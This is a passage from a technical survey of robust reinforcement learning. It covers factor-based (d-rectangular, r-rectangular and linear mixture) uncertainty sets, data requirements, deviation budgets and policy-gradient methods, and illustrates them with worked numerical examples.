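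Separating the factors requires more informative data than ordinary learning does. Suppose the records contain 10,000 treated patients and nobody who waited. An ordinary learner can estimate the value of treating accurately, since it needs only the average over the mixture of mild and severe courses. A robust learner needs the value of each course separately, and the same average could come from a very good mild course or from a severe course that is not so bad.

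The algorithms measure this lack of knowledge with a matrix Λ, the sum of φφᵀ over all records plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of an ordinary learner at a pair is proportional to sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), and that of a robust learner to

Σ_i φ_i · sqrt( (Λ⁻¹)_ii ).

With λ = 1, the ordinary measure for treating is 0.01 and the robust measure is 0.39. Adding records of treated patients shrinks the ordinary measure towards zero, but the robust measure stays at 0.39 until records of untreated patients are added.

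### How much data is enough?

The theorems bound the gap between the best possible robust value and the robust value of the learned policy. Both values depend on the chosen uncertainty set, so a small gap does not mean that the policy earns a high return in the target domain.

In offline learning, the data are K trajectories that another policy generated in the source domain. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Blanchet and colleagues, proposes P²MPO, an algorithm that accounts for both the limited data and the shift to the target domain. It constructs a region of nominal kernels that fit the data, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over both that region and the uncertainty set. Liu and Xu call it computationally intractable because it has to optimise exactly over a class of value functions.

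The offline paper by Liu and Xu gives an algorithm, DRPVI, that can be run in practice. It works backwards from the last step, estimates the robust Q-function by regression, and subtracts a multiple of the robust uncertainty measure above. The gap is then at most proportional to the total uncertainty that the optimal robust policy would encounter under the least favourable kernel in the set. The data must cover what a good policy would encounter not only in the source domain, as in ordinary offline learning, but also after any allowed shift. The paper's lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this requirement.

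A refined version, VA-DRPVI, gives more weight to records from pairs where the next value varies little. It also uses the limited spread of robust values described earlier, which is at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ over H steps. Its upper bound is within a factor of about √d of the lower bound.

In online learning, the learner gathers its own data over K episodes in the source domain. Liu and Xu's online algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, adds the uncertainty measure to the Q-function instead of subtracting it. This raises the estimated value of poorly understood actions, so the learner tries them. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2024) improves on DR-LSVI-UCB with We-DRIVE-U, which weights the regression by variance in a similar way.

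The table compares the bounds on the gap, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming the data cover all d features about equally well. The online figures are averages over the K episodes.

| Result | Data | Gap | With d = 10, H = 10, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P²MPO | recorded | d²H²/√K | 10,000/√K |
| DRPVI | recorded | dH²/√K | 1,000/√K |
| VA-DRPVI | recorded | dH·min(1/ρ, H)/√K | 200/√K |
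| DR-LSVI-UCB | own episodes | d²H²/√K | 10,000/√K |
| We-DRIVE-U | own episodes | dH·min(1/ρ, H)/√K | 200/√K |
| Online lower bound | own episodes | d·√H·min(1/ρ, H)/√K | 63/√K |

None of these expressions contains the number of states or actions. By this measure, We-DRIVE-U is within a factor of √H of the best possible.

However, the better rates apply only with enormous amounts of data. The theorem for VA-DRPVI requires K to be at least on the order of d²H⁶/κ, where κ measures how well the data covers the features and is at most 1/d. With d = H = 10, that is at least about a billion trajectories. The bound for We-DRIVE-U has a further term, d¹⁵H¹³/K, which stays larger than 200/√K until K passes roughly 10⁵¹. This term may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, but while it remains, the theorem is of little use for any feasible run.

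We-DRIVE-U also recomputes its policy only when the data have grown substantially in some direction, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on this term. With d = H = 10 and a million episodes, it changes policy at most about 1,840 times, whereas DR-LSVI-UCB may change it in every episode. This helps when policy changes are costly or risky.

The online bounds also rely on strong conditions. Every policy must visit all the feature directions often enough in the source domain, and no algorithm can enforce this because it depends on the environment. Liu and colleagues prove that without the fail state, the support shift described earlier leaves every algorithm with an average gap of at least a constant times ρH on some d-rectangular problems, however many episodes it runs.

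### What has to stay the same

The d-rectangular model assumes that the learner knows the features, that they are the same in the source and target domains, and that only the factors shift. Two actions with the same features must also have the same reward and the same next-state distribution under every kernel in the set.

In the patient's case, this covers a severe course that turns out worse than expected, but not a treatment that works less often. If treating led to the mild course with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, with both courses unchanged, its average next value would be 0.6 × 8.8 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 6.88, which is below the robust guarantee of 7.52. The delivery van from the second section has the same structure, since the distributions for dry and icy roads are fixed and the weather changes how often each applies.

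Grand-Clément shows that the weights can also vary, provided that they vary separately at each pair. If the probability that treating leads to the mild course can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the worst case is 0.6 × 8.8 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 6.24. But this requires a small minimisation over the weights at every pair, and the robust Q-function is in general no longer linear in the features, so most of the saving in computation and storage is lost.

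The features may also be only approximately right. Ma and colleagues consider a true kernel whose rows lie within an L1 distance ξ of some mixture of factors. An error of that size at one step changes the expected later return by at most ξ times the largest return still to come, and summing over H steps gives a bound of H(H − 1)ξ/2. With H = 10 and ξ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.45 out of a largest possible return of 10, not counting the error's effect on the regression. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, so the same misfit can cause a much larger loss in longer problems.

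## Do factor-based sets tie pairs together, or only shrink the set at each pair?

When rewards depend only on the state and the action, factor-based sets only shrink the set at each pair. An r-rectangular or d-rectangular set, in which every next-state distribution mixes a few uncertain factors, then gives every policy the same robust value as its (s,a)-rectangular extension, which lets the adversary choose the factors separately at each pair. These sets can still be much less conservative than a ball around each row, because they allow a smaller set of distributions at each pair. They were motivated by the idea that shared factors stop the adversary from perturbing each state without regard to the others, but that restriction does not change the robust value here.

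### What the Bellman recursion requires

As explained earlier, the robust Bellman recursion computes the robust value over the rectangular extension of whatever set one starts with. Coupling can therefore change the robust value only in problems where the recursion gives the wrong value for the coupled set.

Grand-Clément and colleagues study when the recursion gives the correct robust value for every policy, discount factor, starting distribution and reward function, including rewards that depend on the next state. They prove that, among closed convex sets, this holds only for s-rectangular sets. If the recursion minimises separately at each pair, it holds only for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

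Their proof uses a strong form of the simultaneous solvability condition described earlier. It requires that, for any choice of a linear function of the transition probabilities at each state, a single kernel in the set minimises all the functions. The last three steps of the following argument for s-rectangular sets come from Grand-Clément's lecture notes.

1. Suppose the recursion is always right. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first reward counts, and let the policy play all actions equally often. The expected reward at each state is then a linear function of that state's transition probabilities, and choosing the rewards amounts to choosing the function.
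2. Start in every state with equal probability. The recursion minimises at each state separately and averages the results. A single kernel can match that average only if it attains the minimum at every state, so simultaneous solvability must hold.
3. Now suppose that a closed convex set U has this property but is not a product over states. Its s-rectangular extension then contains some kernel P' outside U. Let P'' be the kernel in U closest to P'.
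4. Multiply each entry of a kernel by the matching entry of P'' − P' and add up the products. Because P'' is the closest kernel in U, this sum is lower at P' than at any kernel in U.
5. The sum splits into one linear function per state. By simultaneous solvability, some kernel in U minimises all of these functions at once, so no combination of rows from different kernels in U can give a lower sum. But P' is such a combination, which is a contradiction.

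In the two-crossings example, P' can be the impossible corner where each crossing succeeds with probability 0.3, and the closest possible kernel is (0.5, 0.5). The difference between these two points weights both success probabilities equally, which suggests a reward of 1 for success at either crossing. If the traveller starts at either crossing with equal probability and only the first reward counts, the expected reward is (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every p, but the recursion gives 0.3.

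The theorem requires the set to be convex. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with two states and one action, where a kernel is a pair of probabilities, one for each state. Their set consists of the four kernels in which both probabilities are 0 or 1, plus the kernel in which both are ½. It isn't rectangular, since it contains (0, 0) and (½, ½) but not (0, ½). Yet the recursion always gives the right value, because one of the first four kernels is always at least as bad as the fifth. This exception has little practical use, and Grand-Clément's notes account for it by showing that simultaneous solvability holds exactly when the set's convex hull (the set together with all weighted averages of its members) is rectangular.

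The theorem also concerns all rewards at once, so the recursion can still give the right value for a coupled set in a particular problem. For example, it gives the right value of 0.09 when both crossings succeed with the same probability p.

Even if we give up the recursion, we generally need rectangularity to guarantee one policy that is best from every starting distribution. Grand-Clément shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a closed convex set that guarantees such a policy for all rewards and discount factors must be s-rectangular.

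### Why shared factors make no difference to the adversary

Simultaneous solvability is a much weaker condition when rewards depend only on the state and the action, as most papers on factor-based sets assume. The adversary then minimizes the average of the same value function V over next states at every pair. The condition requires only that, for each V, one kernel in the set gives the lowest average of V at every pair.

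An r-rectangular set always satisfies this. In the two-step recursion from the previous section, the worst distribution for each factor is the one with the lowest average of V, regardless of the pair, so an adversary who could choose the factors again at every pair would always choose the same ones.

In the patient example from the previous section, the (s,a)-rectangular extension lets the severe course differ between treated and untreated patients. But the lowest average value that course can have is 2.4 either way, so treating is still worth 7.52 and waiting 5.6.

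Grand-Clément and colleagues prove this equality for every policy, so the best guarantee is also the same. They note that the d-rectangular model is the r-rectangular model with a finite horizon, so the result also covers it. They conclude that coupled sets which the recursion can solve "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". A talk on the same work (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*) calls non-rectangularity "useless" for such sets.

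The equality also settles whether it matters that the unknown parameters stay fixed, as it does for other coupled sets. For the crossings, the route's worst case falls from 0.21 to 0.09 if the adversary may switch to a different kernel in the set each period, depending on the states and actions so far. For a closed convex r-rectangular set, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that this switching does not change the robust value of any stationary policy, so a severe course fixed at its worst does as much harm as one that the adversary can change every month.

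They also construct several larger families with the same properties. In one, some states have independent rows and the remaining states share factors. In another, the weights vary separately in each state, but all states share the same factors. Both families include sets that are neither s-rectangular nor r-rectangular, and in both, the robust value equals that of the s-rectangular extension.

If an r-rectangular set contains every kernel that can occur, its (s,a)-rectangular extension contains every combination of possible rows. The result therefore implies that the factor-based set can't give a better guarantee than the tightest (s,a)-rectangular set containing those kernels. In the crossings example, no choice of factors can give the route a robust value above 0.09 without excluding a kernel that can occur.

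### When shared factors do bind

Shared factors can restrict the adversary if rewards depend on the next state. Suppose two states lead to X with the same unknown probability p, between 0.3 and 0.7, and to Y otherwise. One state gives a reward of 1 for reaching X, and the other gives a reward of 1 for reaching Y. If the process starts in either state with equal probability and only the first reward counts, the expected reward is 0.5 for every p, because a change in p that lowers the expected reward in one state raises it equally in the other. The recursion again gives 0.3, because it uses a different p in each state.

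Rewriting the problem so that rewards no longer depend on the next state doesn't bring the two advantages together. If we split X into two states, one for each origin, and give the reward there, the two original states lead to different places and no longer share a next-state distribution. Keeping the same p in both distributions would then mean linking two separate factors, which an r-rectangular set doesn't allow.

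So the factors tie the adversary's choices together across pairs in some of the problems where the recursion fails. As the previous section showed, computing a policy's worst-case return with next-state rewards is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore suggest looking for new uncertainty sets whose robust problems can be solved efficiently without dynamic programming.

### Where the gain comes from

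The equality compares a factor-based set with its own extension. But users more often choose between a factor-based set and a ball around each nominal row, and in that choice the factor-based set has an advantage.

Let each factor w_i lie within total variation ρ of its nominal distribution μ_i. At a pair with weights φ_i, the distance between the perturbed row and the nominal one is

½ Σ_s' | Σ_i φ_i · (w_i(s') − μ_i(s')) | ≤ Σ_i φ_i · ½ Σ_s' | w_i(s') − μ_i(s') | ≤ ρ.

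The middle step moves the absolute value inside the sum over factors, which can only increase the total. The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. Every row in the d-rectangular set therefore lies in the ball of radius ρ around its nominal row, so the set's robust value is never lower than that of the (s,a)-rectangular set of balls. The containment also holds for Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences, which have the same convexity property.

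The difference can be small. In the patient example, suppose both courses may deviate by 0.2 in total variation. Treating then has a worst-case next value of 5.92, compared with 5.84 for a ball of radius 0.2 around its row. For waiting, the values are 4.60 and 4.40. With the ball, the adversary takes all 0.2 of the probability from "well", the most valuable state. With factors, it has to change the severe course separately, and that course has only 0.1 of its probability on "well". The adversary has to take the other 0.1 from "ill", which lowers the value less.

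Factors help more when some are known better than others. Suppose again that only the severe course is uncertain, with radius 0.2, and that treating earns a reward of 1 now and waiting earns 2.5. The table gives the total robust value of each action.

| Uncertainty set | Treat | Wait | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe course for both actions | 8.52 | 8.10 | treat |
| Severe course chosen separately for each action | 8.52 | 8.10 | treat |
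| Balls of radius 0.04 (treat) and 0.1 (wait) | 8.44 | 7.90 | treat |
| Balls of radius 0.1 for both actions | 7.84 | 7.90 | wait |

The radii in the third row of the table are the smallest that cover the possible transition rows. The severe course has a weight of 0.2 in the transition row for treating and 0.5 in the one for waiting, so a deviation of 0.2 in that course moves these rows by at most 0.04 and 0.1. The last row of the table uses one radius for both actions, as is usual. Treating can then lose as much as waiting, even though treatment makes the severe course less likely, and this reverses the decision.

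In this example, the factors help mainly by showing how exposed each pair is to the uncertainty. An (s,a)-rectangular set keeps most of that benefit if each pair's radius is set according to its exposure. The small remaining difference, such as 8.52 against 8.44, comes from the shape of the per-pair sets. If r-rectangular policies outperform ball-based policies in an experiment whose rewards don't depend on the next state, the reason must be that the sets at each pair are smaller or better shaped.

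The same example shows why comparing sets at equal radius can mislead. A radius of 0.2 around the severe course allows much smaller changes to the rows than a radius of 0.2 around the rows themselves. If the target domain can differ by 0.2 in the distribution after treatment, the factor-based set with that radius does not include that change, and its higher guarantee may not hold.

### Known distributions with uncertain weights

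In a d-rectangular set, the weights are known and the distributions they mix are uncertain. Liu and Xu reverse this in their linear mixture set. For each pair, the learner knows d next-state distributions φ_1(·|s,a), ..., φ_d(·|s,a), the modes mentioned in the delivery example. The nominal kernel mixes them with unknown weights that are the same at every pair:

P0(·|s,a) = Σ_i θ_i · φ_i(·|s,a).

The uncertainty set contains the distributions obtained by moving the weights θ within a radius ρ of their nominal values while the modes stay fixed. With total variation, the adversary shifts weight ρ from the modes with the best average outcome to the mode with the worst. For a small radius, the loss is ρ times the gap between the best and worst modes, rather than between the best and worst states.

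For the delivery van, the average values on dry and icy roads differ by 1.6, so shifting 1/8 of the weight towards ice lowers the expected value by 0.2. This gives the earlier guarantee of 8.0, compared with 7.2 for the smallest total-variation ball that covers the same distributions.

Liu and Xu prove that a total-variation linear mixture set lies inside the (s,a)-rectangular set with the same radius, using the same step as in the d-rectangular case. How much smaller it is depends on the modes. If all the modes at a pair are identical, changing the weights has no effect, so the set contains only the nominal distribution. If there is a separate mode for every combination of state, action and next state, a modified version of the set reproduces the standard (s,a)-rectangular one.

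The comparison with d-rectangular sets is harder because neither model includes the other, and a linear mixture set requires known modes while a d-rectangular set requires known features. Because of these different requirements, Liu and Xu don't give a general ranking, but they draw one case with three next states where the smallest d-rectangular set that covers the linear mixture set is strictly larger.

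The linear mixture set cannot represent a change in the modes, so its guarantee can fail if they are slightly wrong. In the van example, suppose the weather is as expected, but ice turns out to cause breakdowns, so that on icy roads the van is on time with probability 0.1, late with probability 0.7 and broken down with probability 0.2. The average value on icy roads is then 6.6, and the overall average is 7.8, below the guaranteed 8.0. The ball's guarantee of 7.2 still holds. A d-rectangular set with a radius of 0.1 around the dry and icy distributions also guarantees 7.2, so here it has no advantage over the ball.

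### The crossings again

The two crossings fit the linear mixture model with two modes. In one mode only the first crossing succeeds, and in the other only the second does. If these modes have weights p and 1 − p, the first crossing succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Nominal weights of one half each and a total-variation radius of 0.2 let each probability range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the adversary had to choose one pair of weights for the whole trip, the route would be worth 0.21.

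But Liu and Xu define their uncertainty set as a product over state-action pairs, with a separate choice of weights at each pair. The adversary can therefore pick p = 0.3 at the first crossing and p = 0.7 at the second, which gives the route a robust value of 0.09. The linear mixture set is (s,a)-rectangular by this report's definition, with a smaller set at each pair.

Sharing the weights among all pairs at the same time step would not help here, because the traveller reaches the two crossings at different steps and the weights can change between steps.

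The linear mixture set does exclude impossible next states. In the version of the example with an extra state worth −1, neither mode leads to that state, so no weighted mixture of them does either. The route is worth 0.09 under this set, compared with −0.17 under total-variation balls.

A d-rectangular set is less reliable in this respect, because a total-variation ball around a factor can contain distributions that put probability on any state, even one that no real transition reaches.

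### What the shared structure is still good for

Shared structure helps learning even when it doesn't restrict the adversary. In the linear mixture model, the nominal weights are the same at every pair, so a transition recorded at any pair helps estimate the same d weights. The adversary can still perturb the kernel separately at each pair.

Liu and Xu estimate the weights with a regression that predicts which next state occurs from the probabilities that each mode gives it. They then bound the gap between the best robust value and that of the learned policy, given K recorded trajectories of H steps. For total variation, the bound is proportional to

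d·H²·C / √K,

up to a logarithm, where C measures how well the data cover the situations that the best robust policy would meet under the worst kernel. With d = H = 10, this is 1,000·C/√K, however many states there are. In d and H, it matches the known bound for ordinary, non-robust learning in linear mixture models.

The bounds for the other distances are worse. For a chi-squared radius ρ, the bound has an extra factor of 1 + √ρ·H, which is about 33 when H = 10 and ρ = 10. The Kullback-Leibler bound has a factor that can grow exponentially with H. All three bounds also assume a minimum nominal probability for every next state that can occur, which limits how many states each pair can lead to.

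These guarantees apply to an algorithm that optimises over all policies and all plausible weights at once, which is computationally infeasible. The theorems don't cover the two practical algorithms in Liu and Xu's simulations, which estimate the weights and run the robust recursion. The simulations compare these algorithms only with non-robust methods. Liu and Xu leave open how their approach compares with (s,a)-rectangular sets in robustness and data requirements, and how much wrong modes would hurt.

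## What happens when the adversary must keep to one coherent environment?

A real restriction on the adversary links its choice in one state to its choices in other states or at earlier times. The ordinary Bellman recursion can't represent this link because it minimises in each state separately. For some restrictions, the recursion works again if the state includes a record of the adversary's past choices and the decision maker can see that record. Other restrictions need methods that don't use the recursion.

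### A limit on how many states deviate

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from an s-rectangular set but let at most D states depart from their nominal parameters. Setting D = 0 gives ordinary planning, and setting D to the number of states recovers the original set.

The rule makes sense if each state deviates independently with a small probability. Let m be the expected number of deviating states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual number is at most

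m + (L/3)·(1 + sqrt(1 + 18m/L)), where L = log(1/δ).

If each of 100 states deviates with probability 0.02, a 95 per cent guarantee needs a budget of 6 deviating states. With 1000 states it needs a budget of 31, a smaller share of the total. A rectangular set would guard against all 1000 deviating at once.

On the route with ten crossings and a prize of 10,000, suppose each crossing nominally succeeds with probability 0.5, but that probability may drop to 0.3. Each drop multiplies the route's value by 0.6.

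| Crossings that may drop | Guaranteed value of the route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.77 |
| 2 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 (rectangular) | 0.059 |

If staying home is worth 1, the traveller goes when at most four crossings can drop. If each crossing drops independently with probability 0.1, the formula gives 4.6, so a budget of four is enough.

The budget does not help if all ten crossings depend on one shared parameter p. Any change in p changes every success probability, so the budget must be ten to allow it, and the adversary is then as free as it was without a budget. A kernel estimated from data causes a similar problem because nearly every row is slightly off, so Mannor and colleagues also consider fractional deviations.

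### Must the adversary choose in advance?

With a non-adaptive budget, the adversary picks the deviating states once, knowing the policy but not where the process will go. With an adaptive budget, it decides as the process unfolds, and the budget limits the number of time steps with a deviation.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Each state is worth 10, or 0 if the adversary makes it deviate, and the adversary can do this to only one state. A non-adaptive adversary must choose the state beforehand, so the action is worth 5. An adaptive adversary chooses after seeing which state occurs, so the action is worth 0, the same as under the rectangular set. Limiting an adaptive adversary's budget therefore reduces conservatism only when a single path passes through more vulnerable points than the budget covers.

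The non-adaptive version is less conservative but NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment. It can be solved in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain, because the adversary then can't affect how often the process visits each state. The return is the sum of visit frequencies times rewards, so for given frequencies the adversary lowers the rewards in the D states where this reduces the return most. When the reward sets are polyhedra, the best frequencies can be found with a linear programme.

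That result relies on randomised policies. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study deterministic policies, which a hospital might require, in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*. If two actions each lead to a reward of 1 and the adversary can cancel one of the rewards, choosing between the actions with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, but always choosing the same action guarantees 0.

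Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single reward that may change. For that case, an efficient algorithm secures nearly a fifth of the best possible guarantee. For longer problems, no efficient algorithm can secure any fixed fraction unless P = NP. If two transition rows may deviate, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some deterministic policy guarantees more than zero.

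### Counting the deviations that remain

The adaptive version is much easier to solve. Mannor and colleagues add the number of deviations left, d, to the state and work backwards from the last step. Writing r for the reward, the value is

v(s,d) = max over a of min{ r + nominal average of v(s',d), worst allowed value of r + average of v(s',d − 1) }.

At each step, the adversary either keeps the nominal parameters and its budget, or spends one unit to choose the worst parameters. When d = 0, it must keep the nominal parameters. In the example with two crossings and one deviation available, the second crossing is worth 0.3 if the adversary still has its unit and 0.5 otherwise. The first is then worth the smaller of 0.5 × 0.3 (waiting) and 0.3 × 0.5 (deviating), both 0.15. The method needs D + 1 copies of each state, so a modest budget adds little computation.

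The effect on decisions can be large. For example, suppose a courier makes ten flights. Each direct flight is worth 1, or 0 in a storm, and each detour is always worth 0.4. A rectangular set allows a storm on every flight, so the robust policy always takes the detour and guarantees 4. If at most one storm can occur, the recursion gives a policy that guarantees 9. This policy flies direct except on the last flight, when it takes the detour if no storm has occurred.

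This policy requires the courier to know whether a storm has occurred. Mannor and colleagues give cases where that is reasonable, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash. A decision maker can also recognise a deviation when its results would almost never happen under the nominal kernel. Grand-Clément calls the assumption a significant departure from the usual model, in which the decision maker sees only states and actions. In the crossings example, one success is weak evidence about whether its probability was 0.5 or 0.3, so a traveller who could turn back midway would not know how much of the budget was left.

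### Remembering which environments are still possible

In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised deviation budgets to k-rectangular sets, for finite-horizon problems in which the process visits each state at most once. The adversary's choices in visited states can limit its choices in unvisited ones, because all of them must fit a single kernel in the uncertainty set. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unvisited states, the set of choices still available to the adversary can take at most k different forms. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because choices in one state never restrict those in another. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1.

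If the state also records which environments remain possible, the problem becomes (s,a)-rectangular with at most k times as many states, where k is the number of different collections of environments that can remain. Suppose the p shared by the two crossings can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Before the first crossing all three values are possible, and afterwards only the one the adversary used, so k = 4. The recursion compares 0.3 × 0.7, 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.7 × 0.3, and returns the correct guarantee of 0.21. The ordinary recursion gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because it lets the adversary choose p again at the second crossing.

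If p can be any number between 0.3 and 0.7, each value leaves a different collection, so no finite k is enough. If the uncertainty set is instead a union of ten s-rectangular sets, k is finite but can be as large as 1,023, because the past can leave any non-empty selection of the ten still possible.

The decision maker must see the probabilities the adversary chose as well as the resulting states. Without that information, the decision maker can't carry out the policy, and the policy's computed value may be higher than any achievable guarantee. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea to infinite horizons.

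### One budget for the size of all errors

A budget can also limit the total size of the deviations instead of their number. Navdeep Kumar and coauthors (2025) study sets in which a single norm bounds the deviations at all state-action pairs together, in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Such sets arise naturally in statistics, where a joint confidence region around a maximum-likelihood estimate limits all the transition probabilities through one quadratic constraint, as Wang and Si (2026) note in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*.

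Each way of dividing the budget among the state-action pairs gives every pair its own radius, which defines an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set. The joint set is the union of these sets, so the adversary's problem becomes how to divide the budget. For the L1 norm, which sums absolute deviations, this leads to a polynomial-time method for computing a given policy's worst case.

Let the two crossings have nominal success probabilities of 0.5, and let x and y be the reductions.

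| Limit on the reductions | Adversary's choice | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Each at most 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Sum of squares at most 0.2² | 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.129 |
| Sum at most 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.15 |

Like a budget shared among the actions of one state, this suits errors from separate samples but can be too conservative when a common cause moves every row. Covering every p from 0.3 to 0.7 again takes a total budget of 0.4. The adversary can use all of it on one crossing and reduce the route's value to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is worse than the rectangular figure.

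### Following the slope

For sets without such structure, a natural approach is to search in small steps. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) first holds the policy fixed and looks for its worst kernel by changing the kernel in directions that lower the return.

Over a rectangular set, if every state can occur at the start, a kernel that no small change makes worse is the worst overall. Over a coupled set, it may not be. Suppose the shared p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the route is worth 0.21 at p = 0.3, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.24 at p = 0.6. A search for the worst case that starts at p = 0.55 moves to 0.6 and stops there, reporting 0.24 when the true worst case is 0.21. This error is unsafe because the user believes in a guarantee that the policy doesn't have.

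Li, Kuhn and Sutter offer two versions. One adds random noise to each step so that the search can escape such points, and it finds the true worst case, but slowly. The other is deterministic and efficient, and its error is at most proportional to a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular.

The measure is how much more a small step could appear to lower the return if the kernel could move anywhere in the s-rectangular extension. At p = 0.6, the success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Within the coupled set, lowering p raises the route's value at first, so no small step helps the adversary. Within the extension, the adversary can lower the first probability to 0.3 and leave the second alone, which lowers the route's value by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The measure is therefore 0.12, while the actual error is 0.03. For an s-rectangular set, the measure and the error bound are both zero.

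The decision maker finds the best policy through a second search, changing the policy in small steps against the worst kernel for the current policy. Li, Kuhn and Sutter state that their search comes within ε of the best policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. Such a rate follows from subgradient dominance, which means that a policy is globally optimal if no small change improves it. Several papers had claimed this property for general uncertainty sets.

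*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* refutes the claim with a cost-minimisation example that has three states, two actions and two possible kernels. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always choosing one action and 0.505 for always choosing the other, yet any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost. A search that starts at that policy with small steps of size η never moves any action probability by more than 3η.

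The cost under either kernel alone has no such trap, but the robust cost is the larger of the two costs, and a policy change that lowers one can raise the other. The paper also proves that for finite sets of kernels, finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard, although the gradient is easy to compute.

The guarantee is restored if each policy has either a single worst kernel or a robust Q-function, which is one table of worst-case action values that fits the policy everywhere. The (s,a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets satisfy the second condition, as do robust problems with a suitable regularisation term. For s-rectangular sets, the question is open. Outside these cases, a gradient method can improve a policy, but a better one may still exist when it stops.

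### Learning an environment that stays fixed

If the kernel is unknown but never changes, the decision maker can learn about it from experience. In the three-state process, a1 reaches the good state with probability p and a2 with probability 1 − p. When p is either 0 or 1 and γ = 0.9, direct calculation shows that the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37, while a policy that remembers its first result guarantees 4.29.

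The stationary policy reaches the good state half the time, so it earns

½(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ...) = γ/(2(1 − γ²)).

The policy with memory has an even chance only on the first visit and earns the full reward from then on:

γ/2 + γ³ + γ⁵ + ... = γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)).

The ratio of the second return to the first approaches 2 as γ approaches 1, because a single uninformed choice matters less and less.

Adding the kernel with p = ½ removes the advantage, because every policy earns 2.37 under that kernel and so none can guarantee more.

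Learning still helps when the evidence is noisy. If p is either 0.3 or 0.7, each visit gives one piece of evidence about p under either action, since a1 reaching the good state and a2 missing it both point to a high p. The best policy follows the majority of the evidence so far. It guarantees 2.83, compared with 3.32 for someone who knows p.

| Possible values of p | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory |
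|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.83 |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The last row is an instance of a general result. Grand-Clément proves that every closed convex s-rectangular set contains a kernel P* under which the best robust stationary policy is also the ordinary optimal policy, and its return under P* equals its guaranteed return over the whole set. Memory never helps when the kernel is known, so no policy, even one that uses memory, has a higher return under P*. Since P* is in the set, no policy can guarantee a higher return over the set either.

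The two policies have the same guarantee but different returns. If p can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the majority policy earns 2.37 when p = 0.5 and more for every other value, reaching 2.83 at either end, while the equal mixture always earns 2.37. The worst-case criterion ranks them as equals, and a standard robust algorithm returns the mixture. Grand-Clément proves that, for a finite list of kernels, a policy with the best guarantee can earn less than another policy under some kernel and no more under any other. Choosing such a policy loses return in environments that can occur, so removing impossible kernels from the set would not eliminate the loss.

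Finding the best policy with memory is hard in general. It is NP-hard even with only two possible kernels.

### When only the long run counts

If the goal is the average reward per step over an unlimited future, time spent learning does not lower that average. Wang and Si study this case for uncertainty sets of any shape, with an adversary that picks one kernel and keeps it. They define regret as the gap between the reward a policy collects and what it would have collected by earning the true kernel's best long-run average at every step. They prove that any policy whose expected regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over the set, is robust-optimal.

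If the adversary must keep to one transition kernel, the best average reward a policy can guarantee is found by taking the most a decision maker could earn knowing each kernel in the set, and then the smallest of these amounts. This result requires neither rectangularity nor a Bellman recursion, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms already have low enough regret to achieve the guarantee.

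The gain from memory can be large even for a convex set. In the earlier two-state example, the next state is s0 with the same unknown probability p whatever the decision maker does. One action bets that the state will change, and the other bets that it won't. The best policy without memory guarantees an average of −1/3 per step, while a decision maker who knows p earns at least −1/9, with the worst cases at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3. Every transition gives new evidence about p, so a policy that keeps estimating p also guarantees −1/9 in the long run. The argument based on P* doesn't apply here because the set links the two states.

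Learning requires that mistakes be recoverable. If the good and bad states of the three-state process were permanent and p were 0 or 1, the first action would determine which state the process stayed in, and no policy could guarantee better than an even chance of reaching the good one. Wang and Si assume weak communication, which means roughly that a policy can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. They show that without some such condition, every policy can have regret proportional to time.

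A policy can also have a high long-run average reward despite a very bad start. Wang and Si measure this with the transient value, which is the total reward collected up to some time minus the robust average reward multiplied by that time. A learning algorithm must keep exploring, so its transient value can fall without limit, typically in proportion to the square root of time.

One policy avoids this by working in stages of increasing length. In each stage it plays the optimal stationary policy for the worst kernel while testing statistically whether the data fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. False alarms become rarer in later stages. The policy is still robust-optimal, and its transient value never falls below a constant.

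### May the environment change?

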